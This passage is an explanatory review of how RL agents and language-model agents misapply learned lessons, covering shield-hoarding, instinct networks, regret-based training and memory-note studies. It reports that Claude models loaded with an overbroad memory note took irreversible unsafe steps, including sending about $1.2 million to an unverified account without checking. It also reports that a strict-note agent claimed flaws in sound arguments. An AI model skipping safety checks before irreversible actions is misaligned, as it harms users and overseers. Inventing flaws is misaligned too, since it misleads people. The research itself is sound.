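The game gave these agents points for apples but not for shields, which were valuable only because they prevented losses. Their training therefore contained the information they needed to learn when to collect shields. But the rules "collect shields while monsters are around" and "always collect shields" lead to the same actions whenever a monster is present. Training can correct the second rule only when it produces worse results, which almost never happened within 25 steps. If the monsters disappear at step 25 of a 200-step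 episode, the two rules differ for the remaining 175 steps.

So an agent can learn a protective habit without learning what it protects against. The shield collectors behaved like an agent with a stored value, which keeps avoiding the guard after his gun is empty, though they collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. The monsters also took away points rather than ending the episode.

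The same mechanism can make an agent avoid too little. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that always did so. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though its inputs included those losses. Following had always been safe in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop.

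### How much variety an agent needs

Longer training episodes fixed the shield problem. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. In CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training led to a similar improvement, and the agents then went for the coin wherever it was.

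Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition for when too little variety becomes a problem. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop within ε of the best possible average. Let α be the share of training levels where the habit and the real goal require different behavior. If

α ≤ ε

then training can end with an agent that follows the habit everywhere. If such levels make up a share β of the new environment, and the habit can cost more than C on each, this agent can fall short of the best score there by more than βC.

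For example, if 3% of training levels have no monsters and training stops when the agent's score is within 0.05 of the best, an agent that always collects shields can count as fully trained. If 90% of the new levels have no monsters and collecting shields lowers its score by more than 0.5 on each of them, its average score drops by more than 0.45. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will produce it.

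The researchers then measured how many telling levels agents needed in three maze tasks. In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the tests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them, much like the shield collectors. With levels chosen at random, agents learned the right behavior only when about 10% of training levels had plenty of keys. Agents also needed about 10% in a second task, but only 1% in a third. None of the mazes contains a hazard, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how agents learn about dangers.

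An agent can learn from fewer telling levels if training returns to them more often. To do this, the researchers favored levels with high regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own. For an agent that hoards shields, a level full of apples and free of monsters has high regret. A level where the agent dies but could have survived also has high regret, so the method can correct both too much caution and too little. In one maze task, it was then enough for 1% of the levels to be telling.

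The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score on each level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated this as the highest score the agent had reached on the level, one version of the method did worse in Keys and Chests than choosing levels at random. If the agent has never opened many chests on a level, the estimate is low, so the level seems to offer little room for improvement.

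### Keeping avoidance fixed while the task changes

Another approach is to separate avoidance from the rest of the agent and stop training it. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave their agent two networks. A policy network learns each new task by reinforcement learning, and an "instinct" network with fixed weights can override it. For each part of an action, the instinct outputs its own suggestion and a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out

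a = s × a_policy + (1 − s) × a_instinct

The policy controls the agent when s is close to 1, and the instinct takes over when s is close to 0. The researchers evolved the instinct by trying many variants, letting each agent learn several goals, and keeping the variants whose agents reached the goals with the fewest steps into danger. The agent had to find its goal on a flat area with four no-go zones and lost 10 points for every step inside one. It learned to reach new goals without entering the zones, and did better than agents evolved without an instinct.

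The zones stayed in the same places, so this experiment tests whether avoidance carries over to a new goal near an old hazard. The instinct received input on how close the zones were, but it also received the agent's coordinates, so it may have partly memorized the zones' locations.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021), a follow-up, transferred the instinct to new tasks. The researchers first trained it on one simulated robot task, reaching a target among 24 hazard zones. They then combined it with an untrained policy that had to learn another task, such as pushing a box or pressing the right button. While learning, the agent entered hazard zones far less often than an ordinary agent, and it performed about as well on the task. An agent whose policy had trained among hazards but had no separate instinct was somewhat safer than an ordinary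 one, but did significantly worse than the agent with the instinct.

An instinct could prevent every accident by never letting the agent move. To avoid this, the researchers rewarded it by

r = (1 − 100h) × m × 15 × r_task

Here h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, m is the policy's share of control, and r_task is the reward for getting closer to the target. If a step toward the target earns 0.01, the instinct gets 0.15 for leaving the policy in full control on safe ground, but −14.85 in a hazard zone. If it leaves the policy a tenth of the control, it gets 0.015 on safe ground and −1.485 in a hazard zone. It therefore does best by leaving the policy in full control on safe ground and reducing the policy's share in hazard zones.

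This is fairly good evidence that avoidance can carry over to new tasks, because later training doesn't change the weights that store it. However, the sensors report hazard zones separately from all other objects, so avoiding hazards never required recognizing them by their appearance. The fixed weights also couldn't adapt if a hazard became harmless.

### When language agents apply a lesson too widely

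An agent can apply a written note far beyond the situation that produced it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent saved a note of this. In a new session, the researchers loaded the note and gave the agent a high-stakes task with a hidden problem. They counted an irreversible step as unsafe if the agent took it without the check that would have revealed or resolved the problem.

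Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time without a note. With a note, the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. In one example, a note from a task that involved deleting benchmark results led Sonnet to send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Sonnet questioned the payment every time when it didn't have the note.

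The table shows results for everyday tasks in which the agent should have asked the user first. Some agents received the full transcript of the earlier task instead of their own note.

| Unsafe actions | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
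| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote their notes. A model that rated 599 notes judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. But transcripts also led to unsafe actions, even though they recorded exactly what the user had said and when, so the agents must also have applied the lesson too broadly when they used it. The effect was small for Fable 5. The researchers designed the tasks to expose the problem, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

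The agents had learned that they could skip a precaution, and they wrongly skipped it elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that a lesson about danger, such as a warning about a deadly guard, would spread in the same way.

Another experiment in the study more closely resembles learning to avoid a danger. Users described how uncritical feedback had hurt them, for example by letting errors through before an exam, and the agents saved notes about being strict. With these notes, Opus 4.7 was strict even with sound arguments, claiming to find flaws in about 60% of them, compared with about 1% without the notes.

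### When a lesson doesn't travel

Lessons from failure can also be too narrow to help with new tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, let language-model agents learn only from failed attempts at household, shopping, customer-service and other tasks. What the agents saved often helped when they retried a failed task, but it rarely produced lasting improvement on new ones, even after 800 tasks.

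False lessons were part of the reason. Between 20% and 35% of the updates that the researchers checked had lost a condition or were stated with more certainty than the evidence allowed. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified, in four of five comparisons the agents did no better on new tasks than agents without any lessons. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more.

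This seems to conflict with The Memory Trap, where lessons spread too easily, but Liang and colleagues counted harmful actions, while Zhao and colleagues counted completed tasks. A lesson can influence an agent on many new tasks without helping it finish any of them. Permission to skip a check also applies to almost any task, while a correction to one failed search may be useful only on that website. A death may be like that failed search, since it shows an agent one thing to avoid but not how to get through the level.

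### Too little caution, too much, and labels for scope

Whether an agent should avoid something unfamiliar depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a strange figure is deadly with probability p, death costs L points, and walking past a harmless figure gains b points. Avoiding it is better if

pL > (1 − p)b

If the agent loses 10 points for dying and gains 1 for getting past a figure, it should avoid any figure with more than about a 9% chance of being deadly. Most of the figures it avoids may then be harmless, even though it is acting sensibly. If it loses only 1 point for dying, the threshold rises to 50%.

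Failing to avoid a danger is easier to notice than avoiding something harmless. A death appears in the record, but a needless detour only lowers the score slightly, and the agent may never learn that the direct route was safe. An agent that never moves would therefore get a perfect score in a study that counts only deaths. A fair test also has to include harmless situations that resemble the dangerous ones.

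*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses new situations to decide which lessons a language-model agent should keep. When agents were first allowed to save lessons freely, many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Narrowing a harmful lesson's scope could often remove much of the harm and keep the benefit.

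In their method, each lesson states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check this. For the guard, the condition might be "an armed guard is in view" instead of "there is a doorway ahead". The agent tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks: those where it should help, similar tasks where it shouldn't apply, and tasks the agent could already solve. The agent keeps a lesson that helps enough in the first group and does little damage in the others. If the lesson helps but fails in a clearly separate set of cases, the agent narrows the condition once and retests it. In the researchers' tests on websites, apps and other tools, only 3.6% of the lessons agents kept were harmful.

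A simpler measure is to state in each note when it applies. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a memory in which every lesson has a field for when it applies and when it doesn't. This could prevent errors like one in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), where an agent's note recommended a lighter or an oven for changing a substance's state, even though some of those tasks involve freezing.

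Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with a label stating its scope, but they didn't test this. Such a label only works if the agent follows it. When they compared existing notes, the unsafe-action rate was 79% with notes that read as narrow and 86% with the broadest ones.
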